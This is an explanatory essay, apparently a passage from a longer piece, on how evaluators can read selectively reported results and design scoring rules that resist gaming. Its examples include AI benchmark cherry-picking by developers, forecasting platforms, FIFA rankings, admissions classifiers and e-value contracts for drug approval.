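| Share of developers with a result | Highest score withheld | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
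|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

Developers gain less from withholding a result as the evaluator becomes surer that it exists, but even a little doubt protects those with the worst results. This protection harms developers that never ran the test. In the example, the customer rates their models at 33 when the true average is 50, so they would benefit from any record that could prove they have no result to withhold.

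### When the best of ten is worth more than one at random

An evaluator can also prevent unravelling by accepting only a fixed number of results, such as with a form that has room for one score. The evaluated party then submits its best result. Some examiners invite this kind of selection, as when candidates for the *agrégation*, a French examination for teaching posts, draw a couple of subjects at random and choose the one they prefer.

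Di Tillio and colleagues proved that whether an evaluator learns more from a random score or from the highest of several depends on the noise in the scores. In the simplest version of their model, each score is the true level plus noise. The evaluator sees either one random score or the highest of k scores, and knows both k and which kind of score it is.

Selection then raises the score by an amount that the evaluator can calculate and subtract. It also changes the spread of the reported scores, which subtraction can't correct. If the noise follows the bell curve, the spread shrinks. For a model with a true level of 70 and noise of 3 points, 90% of single scores fall between 65.1 and 74.9, a range of almost 10 points. For the best of ten scores, the range is 71.9 to 77.7, or less than 6 points. Ten attempts nearly always include a fairly lucky one, but they rarely include an extremely lucky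 one because the upper tail of the bell curve thins out so fast.

Suppose a customer wants to accept a model with a true level of 73 and reject one with a true level of 70. With one random score and a pass mark of 71.5, the customer wrongly accepts the weaker model 31% of the time and wrongly rejects the stronger one equally often. If the customer instead sees the best of ten scores and raises the pass mark to 75.4, they still wrongly accept the weaker model 31% of the time, but wrongly reject the stronger one only 9% of the time.

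With exponential noise, most scores lie a little above a floor and a few lie far above it. The highest score depends heavily on whether one of the attempts landed far above the floor, so selection makes the evaluator's job harder. With noise from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as yearly flood levels, selection makes the job neither harder nor easier. The table gives the chance of rejecting the stronger model when the pass mark is set to keep wrongful acceptances at 31%. All three kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 3 points.

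| Noise | One random score | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31% | 9% |
| Gumbel | 26% | 26% |
| Exponential | 16% | 35% |

In general, whether a larger pool helps an evaluator who sees the top score depends on F(x), the probability that the noise in one attempt is below x. A larger pool always helps if the curve log(−log F(x)) is concave (bends downwards everywhere) and always hurts if it is convex (bends upwards everywhere). For Gumbel noise the curve is a straight line, so selection only shifts the scores.

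This compares one selected score with one random score. A customer who could average all ten scores in the normal case would reject the stronger model only 0.4% of the time, at the same rate of wrongful acceptance. Selected results can be more informative than the same number of random ones, but they are not a substitute for the hidden results.

The result also does not hold for every kind of selection. For example, a developer might publish a score only if it exceeds some bar. Di Tillio and colleagues found that with normal noise, raising the bar makes the published scores less informative. In the example above, single scores that exceed 75 average 76.2 for the weaker model and 76.8 for the stronger one, so a true difference of 3 points shrinks to about half a point.

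### If the evaluator misjudges the pool

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the results were selected and how many there were to choose from. A customer who receives the best of ten scores but treats it as a single random score, keeping the pass mark at 71.5, will accept the weaker model 97.5% of the time.

Selection does less damage when the pool is small. If the customer unknowingly sees the better of two scores, wrongful acceptances rise from 31% to 52% and wrongful rejections fall from 31% to 10%. Both rates change by 21 percentage points, so a customer who minds both errors equally is no worse off than with one random score. In an earlier version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) found that an unsuspecting evaluator can gain from selection if it was already inclined to reject. But as the pool grows, such an evaluator eventually accepts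 everything.

They also examined an evaluator who suspects selection but isn't sure of it, where the score is equally likely to be a single attempt or the better of two. This evaluator does worse than one who knows the pool size, but often still does better than one who sees a random score, unless it already leaned strongly towards acceptance. The effect of uncertainty about larger pools is an open problem.

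Even with a large amount of data, readers need to know the pool it was selected from. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) cites a study by Hunt Allcott of 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme in the United States. The trials covered more than 8 million people, but the company behind the programme had started with sites where it worked especially well. Results from the first ten sites considerably overstated the effect at the next 101.

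### How people judged selected evidence in the laboratory

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested whether people make the necessary corrections, using a simplified version of the 2017 model. In each round, a computer filled each of two bins with 50 balls, which were either all red or all blue with equal probability. The two bins formed a project worth one point per red ball, so a project was worth 0, 50 or 100 points.

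One player, the researcher, chose a bin, and both players saw its colour. The other player, the evaluator, then accepted or rejected the project. The evaluator earned the project's value for accepting it, or a fixed 10, 40 or 70 points for rejecting it. Both players knew the fixed amount in advance. The researcher earned 100 points if the evaluator accepted and nothing otherwise.

For 30 rounds, the researchers chose blindly. For the next 30, they privately saw the colour of one bin before choosing. The best strategy was then to show that bin if it was red and the other bin if it was blue.

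This strategy changes the project's average value for each colour shown. After a blind choice, the other bin is still equally likely to be red or blue, so the project is worth 75 points on average if the chosen bin is red and 25 if it is blue. A researcher using this strategy shows red whenever at least one bin is red. This happens in three of the four equally likely combinations, and the average value across those three is (100 + 50 + 50)/3, or about 67 points. The researcher shows blue only when both bins are blue and the project is worth nothing.

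Eighteen people played the researcher against 18 evaluators in randomly changing pairs. Another 18 evaluators played against computers that always used the selective strategy. The human researchers used that strategy in 83.9% of their choices, and a third of them used it in every round.

The evaluators adjusted much less than they should have. The correct decision changes with selection in two situations, which the table shows.

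| Points for rejecting | Bin shown | Average value (blind choice, then selection) | Accepted with human researchers | Accepted with computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Blue | 25, then 0 | 60%, then 43% | 88%, then 37% |
| 70 | Red | 75, then 67 | 51%, then 46% | 65%, then 46% |

An evaluator who reasoned perfectly would have gone from always accepting to never accepting in both rows. The decline in acceptance was statistically significant in both rows when the researchers were computers, but in neither when they were human. This suggests that people correct more for selection when they are certain that the other side is doing it. However, acceptance rates in the two groups rarely differed significantly, and the groups were small.

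Evaluators with human partners made less of a mistake than the first row suggests. Their partners departed from the selective strategy in 16% of their choices, so by the paper's formula a project with a blue bin was still worth about 12 points on average, slightly more than the 10 points for rejecting it. Evaluators made the clearest mistake with computer partners, when they gave up 10 points to accept a project 37% of the time even though a blue bin proved it was worthless.

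Degan and colleagues then calculated what each side gained, using the players' actual choices but removing the effect of luck in the draws. When rejecting was worth 40 points, the power to select raised a researcher's chance of acceptance from 59% to 65%. At 70 points, it rose from 29% to 34%. At 10 points, it stayed at about 76%, so the abstract's statement that researchers always benefit is too strong. Against perfectly rational evaluators, selection would have reduced the researchers' chances from 100% to 75% at 10 points, and from 50% to zero at 70.

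Evaluators' average earnings also rose from 46.2 to 48.2 points when rejecting was worth 10, and from 54.2 to 57.3 when it was worth 40, but fell from 69.9 to 68.4 when it was worth 70. A selected bin reveals whether at least one of the two is red, which is all an evaluator needs to know when rejecting is worth 40. When rejecting is worth 70, the evaluator should accept only if both are red, and a selected bin is poor evidence of that. Similarly, an AI agent's best run out of ten is good evidence of whether it can ever do a task, but poor evidence of whether it does so reliably.

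### When the power to choose hurts the chooser

Selecting which result to report never hurt the selectors in the experiment, but in theory it can. Di Tillio and colleagues found that if the noise is normally distributed and the evaluator already leans towards acceptance, reporting the better of two results lowers the selector's chances. The selected result is more accurate information, which mostly gives such an evaluator grounds to reject.

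*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) describes a more serious problem. In its model, a proposer privately sees several possible policies and puts one forward. A responder then accepts it or keeps the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In the main example, a policy worth x to the proposer is worth 2 − x to the responder, and x follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A random policy therefore benefits both sides on average, and 86% of policies benefit both.

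Suppose first that the responder can never judge a proposal. The proposer will then always pick the policy with the highest x. With K policies, the expected value of that x is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. With three policies this is 1.83, and the responder still gains on average. With four it is 2.08, so the responder should reject every proposal, even though most of the available policies would be good for both.

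Now suppose there are eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can judge the proposal, and the proposer doesn't know whether the responder can. If responders who cannot judge always accepted, the proposer would propose selfish policies too often. If they always rejected, the proposer would have no reason to propose a selfish policy, and accepting would become safe. In equilibrium, they accept at a rate that keeps the proposer mostly honest.

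Both sides do worse when the proposer chooses the policy than they would if a random draw picked it. The proposer proposes a mutually beneficial policy 84% of the time, but responders who cannot judge it accept only 17% of the time, and only 34% of all proposals pass. The average payoff is 0.58 for the proposer and 0.10 for the responder. With a random draw, responders who cannot judge the policy would always accept, and the average payoff would be 0.90 for the proposer, about 55% more, and 1.03 for the responder.

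The proposer would do even better, with a payoff of 1.47, by making an enforceable promise to propose only policies that benefit both sides. An unenforceable promise would not work, because if the responder believed it, the proposer would be tempted to break it.

Requiring a proposer to offer several options restores trust only if the menu is broad. With eight policies and a menu of two, responders who cannot judge the policies reject both, because the proposer can include one decent policy for responders who can judge and one selfish policy for those who must pick blindly. The overall acceptance rate falls from 34% to about a quarter. The proposer ends up worse off than with a single proposal, but the responder ends up better off, because one who can judge will sometimes find a decent policy on the menu where a single proposal would have been selfish. When there are very many policies in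 this example, the menu must contain at least 37% of them before a responder who cannot judge them will trust it. By the same logic, asking a developer for its two favourite demonstrations out of fifty should do little to reassure a customer who cannot assess them.

The model concerns policy proposals, so its percentages don't apply to test scores. It is most relevant when the evaluator cannot assess what it receives, for example when a developer picks an obscure specialist benchmark. Selection hurts the selector only if the evaluator is also suspicious. The evaluators whom Degan and colleagues studied were too trusting for this to happen, and a company with customers like them will probably go on selecting. A company whose customers are sceptical and cannot check its claims has a selfish reason to let someone else choose.

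### A procedure for reading selected results

Suppose a vendor reports a score of 76 on a benchmark with noise of 3 points. An outside organisation has tested a rival's model once, and it scored 73. A customer can compare the two models as follows.

Readers can ask what else the vendor could have shown, such as other versions, settings, runs or tests. It helps to ask the vendor in writing, "How many versions did you score on this benchmark before you chose this one?" If the vendor lies, test logs or a former employee could expose it.

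The next step is to estimate how many attempts the vendor chose from. Besides the vendor's answer, the cost of an attempt and the habits of similar companies can help. A rough estimate is enough, because the expected gain from choosing the best attempt grows slowly as the number of attempts rises. In this example, assuming 10 attempts when there were 20 makes the correction 1 point too small, whereas assuming one attempt when there were 10 makes it 4.6 points too small.

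The next step is to subtract the part of the score that is probably luck. If the vendor chose among ten equally good versions, 76 becomes 71.4, which is below the rival's score. If the ten versions' true levels vary as much as the noise does, only 3.3 points are luck and the corrected score is 72.7. A customer who doesn't know how many versions the vendor tried can work out how many it would take to produce the 3-point lead by luck alone. Here it would take four equally good versions, so the customer only has to judge whether the vendor is likely to have tried that many. These corrections assume that the noise is normally distributed. Where that is doubtful, a fresh run of the released model is more useful.

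Finally, the customer can estimate a score for each missing result that the vendor hasn't explained. Suppose that comparable models' scores on a well-known safety test are spread evenly between 60 and 80, that the vendor reports no result for it, and that the customer thinks there is a 75% chance that the vendor ran it. Dye's cut-off is then a third of the way up the range, so the customer should treat the missing score as about 67 rather than the average of 70. If the vendor refuses to say whether it ran the test, the customer has reason to raise the 75%, and at 96% the estimate drops to about 63. A good explanation that the customer can check is a reason to raise the estimate. If tasks are missing within a test, the customer can also count each one as a failure and see whether the vendor still has the better score.

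## Scoring rules that reward selection and rules that resist it

An evaluator that receives several results has to combine them into one score, and some ways of combining them reward selection. Most of the weaknesses let a party gain by withholding a result it already has or by making more attempts. If a university counts only an applicant's best SAT score, students have no reason to hide a low score, but they have a reason to retake the test. If it averages whichever scores students send, retaking the test doesn't by itself raise the expected average, but students can raise the average by leaving out low scores.

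### Forecasters who choose their questions

Forecasting websites ask questions such as whether a prime minister will leave office by a certain date, and rank people by the accuracy of their probabilities. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

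If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when p equals q. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The first term measures how uncertain the event is, which skill can't reduce, so a forecaster can avoid it only by leaving the question out.

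Suppose a site ranks forecasters by average Brier score, where lower is better. It has ten easy questions, each with a true probability of 10%, and ten hard ones, each with a true probability of 40%. Ana knows every probability and answers all 20 questions. Her expected score is 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.24 on the hard ones, an average of 0.165. Ben gives the easy events a 20% chance, for an expected score of 0.10, and skips the hard questions. His expected average is better than Ana's, although her forecasts are more accurate on every question he answers.

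Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average of p(1 − p) should answer only questions whose probability is below p or above 1 − p. After the easy questions, Ana's average is 0.09, so she should skip everything between 10% and 90%, even though she knows the probabilities exactly. Any forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen her average whatever the outcome. A forecast of 40%, for example, scores either 0.16 or 0.36.

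Ben can profit from this just by recognising which questions are easy, without knowing any outcomes in advance. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, asked whether good and bad forecasters choose their questions differently. If they do, an evaluator could learn something from the choice that the Brier score doesn't measure.

### Scoring against other people

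A site can correct for difficulty by comparing each forecaster with other people who answered the same questions. Suppose nine others answer all 20 questions and average 0.12 on the easy ones and 0.30 on the hard ones. Ana beats their average by 0.03 on the easy questions and 0.06 on the hard ones, or 0.045 overall. Ben beats it by only 0.02, so Ana now ranks ahead of him.

Scoring by average lead still rewards selection, because Ana can raise hers from 0.045 to 0.06 by skipping the easy questions. It especially discourages forecasting on questions where the crowd is confident. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and Ana knows that the event will not happen, her forecast of 0% beats the crowd's by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to lead by at least 0.05, so someone with valuable information about an overestimated risk may score better by withholding it.

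Adding up the leads instead of averaging them removes this problem. A skipped question then counts as zero, and Ana should answer whenever she expects to beat the others. But a sum also rewards answering more questions. If two other people forecast 20% and 60%, someone who knows nothing about the question can copy their average, 40%, and beat their average score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average forecast never does worse than skipping the question. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster on the website Metaculus, thought that mindless copying could bring a new user into the site's top 100 within a few months under the scoring it used then.

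Relative scores also depend on who else forecasts. Ben could open a puppet account that forecasts 90% on every easy question. Its expected score of 0.73 would worsen the others' average on those questions from 0.12 to 0.18, and Ben's lead would rise to 0.081. Ben would win again, because Ana's average lead would rise only to 0.076. Half her questions are hard ones, which the puppet skips.

When Metaculus designed its Peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question, it first ranked people by their average score. The winners were lucky users who had answered fewer than five questions. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus then decided to bring every user with fewer than 40 questions up to 40 by adding imaginary questions with a score of zero.

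The noise formula explains why this works. If luck on a single question has a standard deviation of s, an average over five questions has a standard deviation of 0.45s, compared with 0.16s for 40 questions. The luckiest averages therefore tend to come from people with few answers. The average of five real scores and 35 zeros has a standard deviation of only 0.06s. Beyond 40 questions, the score is an ordinary average, and Metaculus concedes that strategic users may have a reason to skip some questions. Its tournaments add up the scores instead, and users get zero for any question they leave out, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

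### Filling in the blanks

Alternatively, the site can score everyone on all 20 questions and fill each blank with a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. Ben's average rises to 0.175, and Ana wins. Honest forecasters should never expect to gain from a blank under this rule, because q(1 − q) is never more than 0.25. Scoring a blank as a complete failure, at 1, would raise Ben's average to 0.55. This is a stronger deterrent, but it is harsh on someone who missed the hard questions because of illness.

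| Rule | Ana (20 answers) | Ben (10 easy answers) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.165 | 0.100 | Ben |
| Average lead over nine others (higher is better) | 0.045 | 0.020 | Ana |
| Sum of leads (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.20 | Ana |
| Fixed set, blanks filled with 50% (lower is better) | 0.165 | 0.175 | Ana |
| Fixed set, blanks count as failures (lower is better) | 0.165 | 0.550 | Ana |

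A default score for missing results removes the gain from withholding only if it is at least as bad as the results the party would want to hide. Counting a missing answer as wrong meets this condition in an ordinary benchmark.

A fixed set also needs fixed weights. Sempere and Lawsen found that the weights varied on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site that averaged each forecaster's score over the time a question was open. If an event happened early, the question closed and the first few days received all the weight. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year and resolves to "no". The honest forecast for the first two weeks is 10%, but a forecast of 74% has the best expected score, because those two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens and only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. Metaculus avoids this by averaging over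 the full scheduled period and scoring the days after an early resolution as zero.

### Adjusting for difficulty

When two parties have answered different questions, an evaluator can estimate how hard each question was and subtract that difficulty from the score. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with expert human forecasters, does this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that plain Brier scores worked while everyone forecast the same questions but stopped working when the sets differed.

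On the benchmark's main leaderboard, the difficulty of a question taken from a prediction market is the Brier score of the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports how well several scoring rules recovered the true order of forecasters in the institute's simulations. The rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match, was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted score, 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

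Difficulty adjustment fully resists selection only if a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts and found that the average forecaster did best, relative to the market, on questions priced closest to 50%. The average forecaster's score relative to the market was 0.035 better on these questions than on those priced near 0 or 100%, a gap about twice the expert forecasters' overall lead over the market. For the strongest entries, the gap was 0.013. A forecaster who could pick the questions would therefore gain by choosing those the market is unsure about. The experts' own mix of questions did not give them this advantage.

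ForecastBench requires forecasts for 95% of the questions and fills missing ones with 50%. Filling them with the market price would have been a poor choice, because most entrants would have lost nothing by leaving blanks. By Dominus's calculation, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than someone who submitted the market price they had been shown.

No adjustment for difficulty prevents gains from extra attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one expert who expected some AI system to pass the human mark by chance, given enough evaluations. Good Judgment sells forecasts and so has an interest in the comparison, but the statistical point is sound. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price and found 90 whose true lead could be zero. About two of these should appear to beat the market by luck alone, and two did,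 an AI system called Cassi and the experts' median forecast. Neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus gives both some credit because other people had singled them out before the analysis. However, Cassi had attracted attention by ranking above the experts on the same leaderboard, so any luck in its score also helped get it singled out.

### The rules compared

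The table assumes that the party sees each result before deciding whether to report it, and that attempts are free.

| Rule | Can it gain by withholding? | Can it gain by adding attempts? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over chosen items | Yes, by dropping anything below its average | Yes, if it can drop the bad ones |
| Sum of points that are never negative | No | Yes |
| Sum of gains and losses | Yes, by dropping the losses | Yes, if it expects gains or can drop losses |
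| Maximum | No | Yes |
| Minimum over required items, one attempt each | No | No |
| Average adjusted for difficulty | Yes, by keeping items that suit it | Yes, if it can drop the bad ones |
| Average relative to others on the same items | Yes, by keeping its biggest leads | Yes, if it can drop the bad ones |
| Fixed set, missing item counts as a failure, one attempt each | No | No |
| Fixed set, missing item gets a default, one attempt each | Only if the result is worse than the default | No |

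The minimum suits cases where one failure matters more than many successes, such as a safety certificate that requires a good result in each of five tests. Noise now lowers the party's score on average. If all five true levels are equal and each result has noise of 3 points, the lowest result will be about 3.5 points too low on average. The protection also depends on allowing only one attempt per test, because a party that can retake each test until it is satisfied can select its best result on all five.

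### Why no rule solves both problems

Every rule in the table that resists both kinds of gain fixes the set of items and the number of attempts. This is no coincidence. Let S(A) be the score that a party gets for a set of results A, and let x be one more result. The party never has a reason to withhold x only if

S(A with x) ≥ S(A)

for every possible x. Now suppose that x is pure noise, such as a rerun of the same model. By this condition, x can't lower the score. If it sometimes raises the score, the expected score must go up, and the party gains by rerunning a model that hasn't improved.

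The expected gain is zero only if x never raises the score, which means the evaluator ignores added results. So as long as the party controls the set and its additions count, it can gain by withholding results, adding attempts, or both. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the set or by penalizing attempts.

The penalty has to apply when the party makes the attempt. If it applies only to reported results, a developer can run ten versions in private, report one and be penalized once. The penalty needed depends on the gains, calculated earlier, from choosing the best of several attempts. With noise of 3 points, a second attempt raises the expected maximum by 1.7 points, a third by 0.8 and a fourth by 0.5. A penalty equivalent to 1 point per attempt would therefore stop a developer after the second attempt, and one above 1.7 points would stop it after the first.

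Prizes for the top few places can reward noise even when the questions are fixed. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. With honest forecasts, this player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Deliberately misstating the uncertainty on two of the questions raised this to 17.3%. They ran each setting 5,000 times, which leaves chance variation of about half a percentage point, too little to explain the difference. A player who wins nothing for fifth place has little to lose from a forecast that makes both very good and very bad results more likely.

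### Football teams that stopped playing friendlies

International football shows what happens when teams scored by an average can choose their own matches. FIFA, the sport's governing body, uses its world ranking to seed teams in World Cup draws, so a better rank can mean easier opponents.

*Dynamic Network 3 -- 0 FIFA Rankings* (2018) gives the formula that FIFA used from 2006 until 2018:

points for a match = M × I × T × C

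M is 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. I is the importance of the match: 1 for a friendly, 2.5 for a World Cup qualifier, 3 for a continental tournament and 4 for the World Cup. T is 200 if the opponent is ranked first; otherwise it is 200 minus the opponent's rank, with a minimum of 50. C reflects the strength of the teams' regions and is at most 1. FIFA averaged each team's points within a year, then added the averages for the last four years with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

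A friendly could therefore never earn more than 3 × 1 × 200 × 1 = 600 points. theScore's *FIFA rankings review could lose 'loophole' used by top seed Poland* gives averages of 651 points per match for Spain and 790 for Poland before the 2018 World Cup draw. Neither team could have raised its average by playing a friendly, even by beating the best team in the world. If Poland's average came from six matches, that win would have cut it to about 762 points, and a defeat to 677.

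Several teams benefited from playing few friendlies. According to The Ringer (2017), Switzerland did so before the 2014 World Cup and was seeded above the Netherlands, England and Italy. Wales then went 17 months without a friendly and entered the top group of seeds for the 2018 qualifiers, ahead of France and Italy. The Day's *Romania, Wales set to be surprise World Cup top seeds* reports that the Romanian and Welsh federations had both spotted the advantage. *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* (2017) attributes Poland's high seeding partly to avoiding friendlies in the year before the draw. According to Inside World Football's *FIFA to review ranking after report says WC seedings are being gamed*, England would have had more points if it had skipped its recent friendlies than if it had won them all.

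The teams that benefited were also playing well. Wales reached the semi-finals of Euro 2016, and Poland had excellent results in qualifying. Avoiding friendlies helped keep their averages high, but the seedings don't show how much of each team's rise came from avoiding them.

In August 2018, FIFA replaced the average with a version of the Elo formula in which the constant K depends on the importance of the match, from 5 for some friendlies to 60 for the late rounds of the World Cup. If the ratings are accurate, the expected change in a team's rating from any ordinary match is zero, so a team gains nothing on average by avoiding it. FIFA listed this among the benefits of the change.

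An overrated team can still gain a little by not playing. If a team rated 100 points too high plays a friendly with an importance of 10 against an accurately rated team with the same rating, it should expect to lose about 1 point. The formula also has no term for home advantage, so a team can gain by playing its friendlies at home. These gains are much smaller than those under the old rule.

FIFA made one exception that brings back the noise problem, which is that teams can't lose points in the knockout rounds of a major tournament. When two equally rated teams meet in a World Cup quarter-final and one wins without a penalty shoot-out, the winner gains 30 points and the loser keeps its rating instead of losing 30. Each team can therefore expect to gain 15 points on average just by playing. *FIFA ranking* (2022) notes that the rule inflates the total number of points. *The allocation of FIFA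 World Cup slots* (2023) describes a possible vicious circle if rankings determine how many places each region gets, in which regions with more teams at the World Cup play more knockout matches, gain more points and keep their places. However, teams can't schedule extra knockout matches and have to qualify for each one.

### Scheduling in American college sports

College teams in the United States also have some control over whom they play, and rankings help determine which of them enter national championships. *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (Feldman, 2026) compares the main ranking methods. Methods based only on wins and losses can encourage teams to avoid risky opponents and to pick a schedule that looks strong in the formula. Counting the margin of victory reduces some of these incentives, but gives teams a reason to keep scoring after they have effectively won. Capping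 the margin that counts can discourage this, but discards some information.

Feldman also points out that a win over a weak team can lower the winner's rating. For example, a simplified rating might average a team's own share of wins and its opponents' average share of wins. A team with eight wins in ten matches, against opponents who win 60% of theirs, has a rating of 0.70. If it then beats a team that wins only 10% of its matches, its own share rises to 0.82, but its opponents' average falls to 0.55 and its rating drops to 0.69.

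The NCAA, which runs most college championships, uses a rating called the NCAA Power Index in some sports. Once a team has a minimum number of wins, the index can drop further wins that would lower the team's rating. The evaluator thus leaves out these wins itself, by the same rule for every team, and teams need not fear compulsory matches against weak opponents. The noise argument still applies to the extra wins, which can raise a rating but not lower it, although losses still count. Feldman's paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often teams choose schedules for these reasons. It concludes that no ranking system completely resists manipulation.

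### Applicants who can hide a test score

A fixed set is hard to impose when some people lack items for innocent reasons. Many American universities accept either of two admissions tests, the SAT or the ACT. Some applicants take both and report only the better result, and a university can't tell them apart from applicants who took only one. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues studied how to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as "accept" and "reject", when applicants behave this way (*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, 2021).

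In their example, each score is either high or low. The university would like to accept applicants whose only score is a high ACT score and reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. But the second group can hide their SAT scores and look like the first, so the university has to accept both groups or reject both.

Suppose 30 applicants took only the ACT and scored high, and 20 of them deserve a place. Another 40 have a high ACT score and a low SAT score, and 10 of them deserve a place. If nobody withheld scores, the university would accept the first group and reject the second, making 20 mistakes. If the second group can hide their SAT scores, the university can't tell the groups apart and has to accept or reject both. Accepting both produces 40 mistakes and rejecting both produces 30. The best available policy is to reject both, so 20 deserving applicants who hid nothing lose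 their places.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if withholding information never improves an applicant's result. They prove that every truthful classifier is equivalent to a collection of separate rules, each of which requires particular information and rejects anyone who lacks it. An applicant who passes any one rule is accepted. One rule might require a high SAT score, and another might require adequate scores on both tests. Reporting everything makes every rule available, so applicants have no reason to hide a score.

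This is a maximum over rules, so another test can only help an applicant. Applicants might therefore take extra tests in the hope of a lucky score. The model avoids this problem by assuming that each person's set of tests is fixed.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues developed three ways to build truthful classifiers. MINCUT considers every combination of information and finds the decisions with the fewest errors, while ensuring that hiding something can't help. It is optimal if the university knows exactly how common each combination is, but it can fit the training data too closely. HILL-CLIMBING trains several ordinary classifiers on different subsets of the information, repeatedly adjusting each one to handle the cases that the others reject. The simplest method, IC-LR, gives each piece of information zero or more points and adds them up. A missing item counts as zero, so leaving something out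 can't raise the total.

They tested the methods on credit applications from four countries, after deleting 20% of the data at random to represent information missing for innocent reasons. Half the applications in each set deserved approval, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table compares IC-LR with ordinary logistic regression, a standard classifier. In this test, logistic regression filled in missing values with typical ones. Both methods used all the available information, with numbers sorted into categories.

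| Data | Ordinary method, honest applicants | Ordinary method, strategic applicants | IC-LR, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

Protection against withholding lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, while the ordinary method did no better than guessing on two of the four data sets when applicants withheld information strategically. These applicants knew the classifier and responded to it perfectly, so real losses would probably be smaller. In a version with only four pieces of information, the ordinary method did as well as HILL-CLIMBING on the Australian and Polish data. The typical values it used for missing data happened to count against applicants there, which gave them little reason to hide anything, as in the forecasting example.

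### Making a worthless product unprofitable to submit

A regulator who can't set the number of attempts can try to make each one cost more than it is worth. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that doesn't. A trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to earn only $5 million from a trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects a profit of $40 million. With the same error rates and 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

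Bates and colleagues' solution uses e-values. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the product doesn't work. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the product works. It is like the payout on a $1 bet that the product works.

For example, suppose half of patients recover without treatment and a company claims its drug raises the recovery rate to 80%. The e-value starts at 1. Each recovery multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the drug does nothing, the average multiplier is ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 1, so the company can't expect the e-value to grow. If the drug works as claimed, the average multiplier is 1.36, and the expected e-value after ten patients is about 22.

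The regulator then limits the company's profit to the trial's cost times the e-value. If eight of ten patients recover in a $10 million trial, the e-value is 6.9 and the company may earn up to $69 million. A company with a useless drug can expect to earn no more than the trial cost. Bates and colleagues prove that contracts with this property give the regulator the best guaranteed result when it doesn't know how many applicants have useless products. Any contract that makes useless products profitable could attract an unlimited number of them.

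These contracts also remove the gain from choosing the best of several trials. E-values are never negative, so the highest of N can't exceed their sum, and if the drug is useless, the expected value of that sum is at most N. A company that runs N trials and hides all but the best can therefore expect to earn no more than the trials cost. This works even if the regulator never learns about the hidden trials, as long as the company pays the full cost of each one.

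The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can choose how strict its tests are, though it doesn't cap profits. If an approved drug earns R and a trial costs C, submitting a useless drug is unprofitable on average when its chance of approval is below C/R. The table shows the expected profit from a useless drug under three simplified approval standards, assuming total trial costs of $50 million.

| Approval standard | Chance that a useless drug passes | If approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
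|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two trials succeed | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial succeeds at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Either of two trials succeeds | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The same two trials can be judged by the standard in the top row, which requires both to succeed (a minimum rule), or by the one in the bottom row, which requires only one to succeed (a maximum rule). The maximum rule makes approval of a useless drug 79 times as likely. Bates and colleagues describe it as looser than the FDA's usual practice, but note that the agency approved aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed.

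### How strict the threshold should be

A very strict standard keeps out useless products but can discourage companies with useful ones from applying. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that choose whether to apply and how many patients to test. The regulator sets a threshold for the p-value, the probability of results at least as good as those observed if the product were no better than the existing treatment.

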